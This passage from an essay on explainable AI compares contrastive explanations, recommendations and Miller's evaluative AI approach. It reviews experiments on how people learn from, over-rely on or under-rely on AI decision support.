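Buçinca and colleagues designed their comparison to correct a likely mistake, whereas a why-not explanation like the wristband's states which condition was not met. If people learn because the comparison corrects their mistake, the choice of alternative should matter a good deal. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. People learned more with the predicted alternative than with a random one (47 against 41 per cent), but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that even a random exercise from the list usually suited the character in some way.

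The group that chose first is a greater problem for this account. Their comparisons dealt with the exercise they had chosen, which is the best target for a correction, yet they did not learn significantly more than people who got one-sided explanations. They may have learned less than expected because they saw fewer comparisons, since they got a one-sided explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. They may also have paid less attention to advice that kept contradicting them. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

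The explanations also differed in how much information they contained. A statement of unmet conditions concerns only the alternative, and may mention only one of several things the alternative requires. The comparison for Natalie describes both exercises and includes a point in favour of the one the AI rejected. It may have taught people more simply because it gave them facts about two exercises rather than one. To test this, the researchers would need another group that read one-sided descriptions of both exercises, without comparing them.

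In the 2025 experiment, learning the task overlapped with understanding the system, which is what the 2009 experiment tested. The correct answers came from the specialist's weights, which also produced the AI's correct recommendations and its explanations, so someone who worked out the AI's rule would have done well on the final test too.

What people already know may matter more. Most adults have some idea of what pilates and boxing are good for, so they can be wrong in predictable ways, and a short correction can build on the rest of what they know. Someone who has never seen the wristband has no beliefs about how it works, so a complete rule is a better start. This is also a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by teaching half the participants a mistaken rule for the wristband and then giving everyone either "why" or "why not" explanations. If it is right, "why not" explanations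 should work better among those who learned the mistaken rule.

The Sokoban experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues fits this idea, since naming a move's unmet condition helped players who had just tried that move. But no group received one-sided reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of explanation works better.

### The objection that a comparison still steers people

Tim Miller, whose survey did much to bring contrastive explanation into AI research, later criticized how designers use it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who help with decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you reasons for and against it. Miller compares contrastive explanation to Bluster's approach and calls it "persuasive" because it explains only why the recommendation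 is better than the other options.

A system that only justifies its own recommendation leaves out most of the possible comparisons. Seven exercises form 21 pairs, and only six include the recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong, the person may need one of the other 15.

Miller's alternative is hypothesis-driven decision support, which he also calls evaluative AI. The person chooses which option to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending anything. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a mark on a patient's skin. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, and the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The system then gives the mark's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change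 of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that people first use intuition to narrow down the options and then look for evidence about each. Miller also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by J. W. Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

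The exercise experiment gives Miller's criticism some support. For the four characters where the AI was wrong, the system compared one poor choice with another that it presented as worse. Every fact in such an explanation could be true while the best exercise was left out. People copied the wrong recommendation 58 per cent of the time with the predicted comparison, the same rate as with one-sided explanations. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI support were right 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it.

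Choosing first did not protect people from bad advice either, since those who did so copied the wrong recommendation 59 per cent of the time. Earlier studies had found that people resist bad advice better after making their own decision. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a comparison aimed at the person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel this effect.

People who rejected the recommendation were also more likely to pick the alternative if they had seen it on the screen, and it made little difference whether the system had predicted that alternative or drawn it at random. They had felt freer when they saw two options, but the system had selected both. A designer could add reasons against the recommendation, as the mock phone shop in the previous section did. But Natalie's explanation already contains such a reason and still ends with an instruction to prefer pilates.

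### Evidence about every option

Miller's proposal needs a way of measuring evidence for an option that the system would not recommend. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, a measure from statistics. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is

woe(h, x) = log [P(x given h) / P(x given not-h)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a house is expensive. If 30 per cent of expensive houses are new but only 10 per cent of other houses are, then being new has a weight of log 3 ≈ 1.10. If 20 per cent of expensive houses have an old kitchen but 40 per cent of other houses do, then an old kitchen has a weight of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

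If the features are independent in both groups, their weights add up. A new house with an old kitchen has a total weight of 0.41, which multiplies the odds of its being expensive by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a third of all houses are expensive, the odds rise from 0.5 to 0.75, a probability of about 43 per cent. The measure is already a comparison, because each weight depends on how common the feature is among houses that are not expensive.

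Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six features of each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. One group also saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no recommendation.

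Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers scored these estimates with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. In the table, over-reliance is the share of cases in which people followed the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance is the share in which they did not follow it when it was right.

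| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence for every price led to significantly better Brier scores than either of the other formats, and people took no longer. It greatly reduced over-reliance compared with a recommendation, but people also rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

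By the paper's formula, someone who gave each price an equal chance and then guessed would average about 0.22, a better score than any of the three groups achieved. The AI was deliberately wrong about half the houses, and people were often confident in answers it had led them to. The third format reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

In a second experiment, 95 people judged the same houses and explained each answer in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price relied on it more often than the other groups. Some noticed that two prices had equally strong support and took this as a sign that the AI was uncertain. People who saw evidence without knowing which price it belonged to tended to ignore it and use what they knew about houses instead.

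### Evidence on request

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the proposal with a different task and got a less favourable result. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They received £3, plus a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. Always answering 50 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.25 and no bonus.

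The study had five groups. One worked without help, one saw the AI's estimate, one saw all the evidence for and against a high income, and one saw both the estimate and the evidence. The fifth group, which represented Miller's proposal, had one button to reveal the evidence for a high income and another to reveal the evidence against it. Kornowicz had found in a pretest that people struggled with evidence in bar charts, so he added a written version.

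The buttons did not significantly improve people's estimates. Participants made little use of the evidence and described how they had decided much as people with conventional AI support did. Miller had warned that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may well ignore evidence too.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. The income task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and exploring several hypotheses had little benefit. People also judged only four cases, so they had few chances to learn how to use the evidence.

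Miller intended his proposal chiefly for experts making decisions in their own field, but neither experiment involved such experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that uses an image to show evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, but Kornowicz noted that nobody had yet tested it on users.

Buçinca and colleagues cite a related 2024 study of fact-checking by Chenglei Si and others. A language model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, which made people rely less on the model's wrong answers. In an earlier experiment, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that people learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with a recommendation.

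### What defenders of recommendations can reply

The best reply starts from how often the AI is right. Le and colleagues chose houses on which it was wrong half the time, which favours any format that makes people more sceptical. According to the paper's formulas, people with a recommendation gave the right answer in 82.2 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 26.1 per cent when it was wrong. With evidence for every price, the figures were 75.6 and 46.7 per cent. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the two formats lead to equally many right answers when

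82.2a + 26.1(1 − a) = 75.6a + 46.7(1 − a),

which gives a ≈ 0.76. With a more accurate AI than that, people would do better with a recommendation. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, they would be right in about 77 per cent of cases with a recommendation and 73 per cent with evidence for every price.

This calculation assumes that people would react to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, although they might trust an AI more once they noticed that it was usually right. The paper's text also describes over-reliance as agreeing with the AI's wrong answer, which is narrower than its formula. Under that description, the break-even point would be lower, because some people who rejected the AI's wrong answer would have picked another wrong one. A hospital might still prefer to show evidence for every option if the errors that follow bad advice are especially harmful.

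Defenders can also point out that evidence influences people's choices. One house in the experiment had a high price, but all the evidence favoured medium, and everyone who saw evidence for every price chose medium. A careful reader can add up the weights and work out what the AI would have recommended, so leaving out the recommendation does not fully hide it. In Miller's own skin-cancer example, the system begins by ruling out four of the seven diagnoses.

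Miller accepts that recommendations suit some situations, such as when stakes are low, time is short or there are very many cases to decide. He also expects his approach to demand more effort, which people generally prefer to avoid. When he described the two friends in a talk, more than 100 people preferred Prudence and three preferred Bluster, but stating a preference doesn't show that they would make the extra effort in practice.

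People can also learn when they are shown recommendations. The participants who improved most in the exercise experiment saw one every time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest comparing the recommendation with an alternative only when the AI is confident, which would reduce how often people see an argument for a wrong answer. This depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always the case. Le and colleagues' model had little uncertainty about half of the wrong predictions they selected.

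Miller also suggests that a system could give the evidence for one hypothesis rather than another, for any two the person wants to compare. A doctor could then ask why a mark might be melanoma rather than basal cell carcinoma, even if the system favoured neither. The answer would have the form of a why-not explanation, but the doctor would choose both sides of the comparison.
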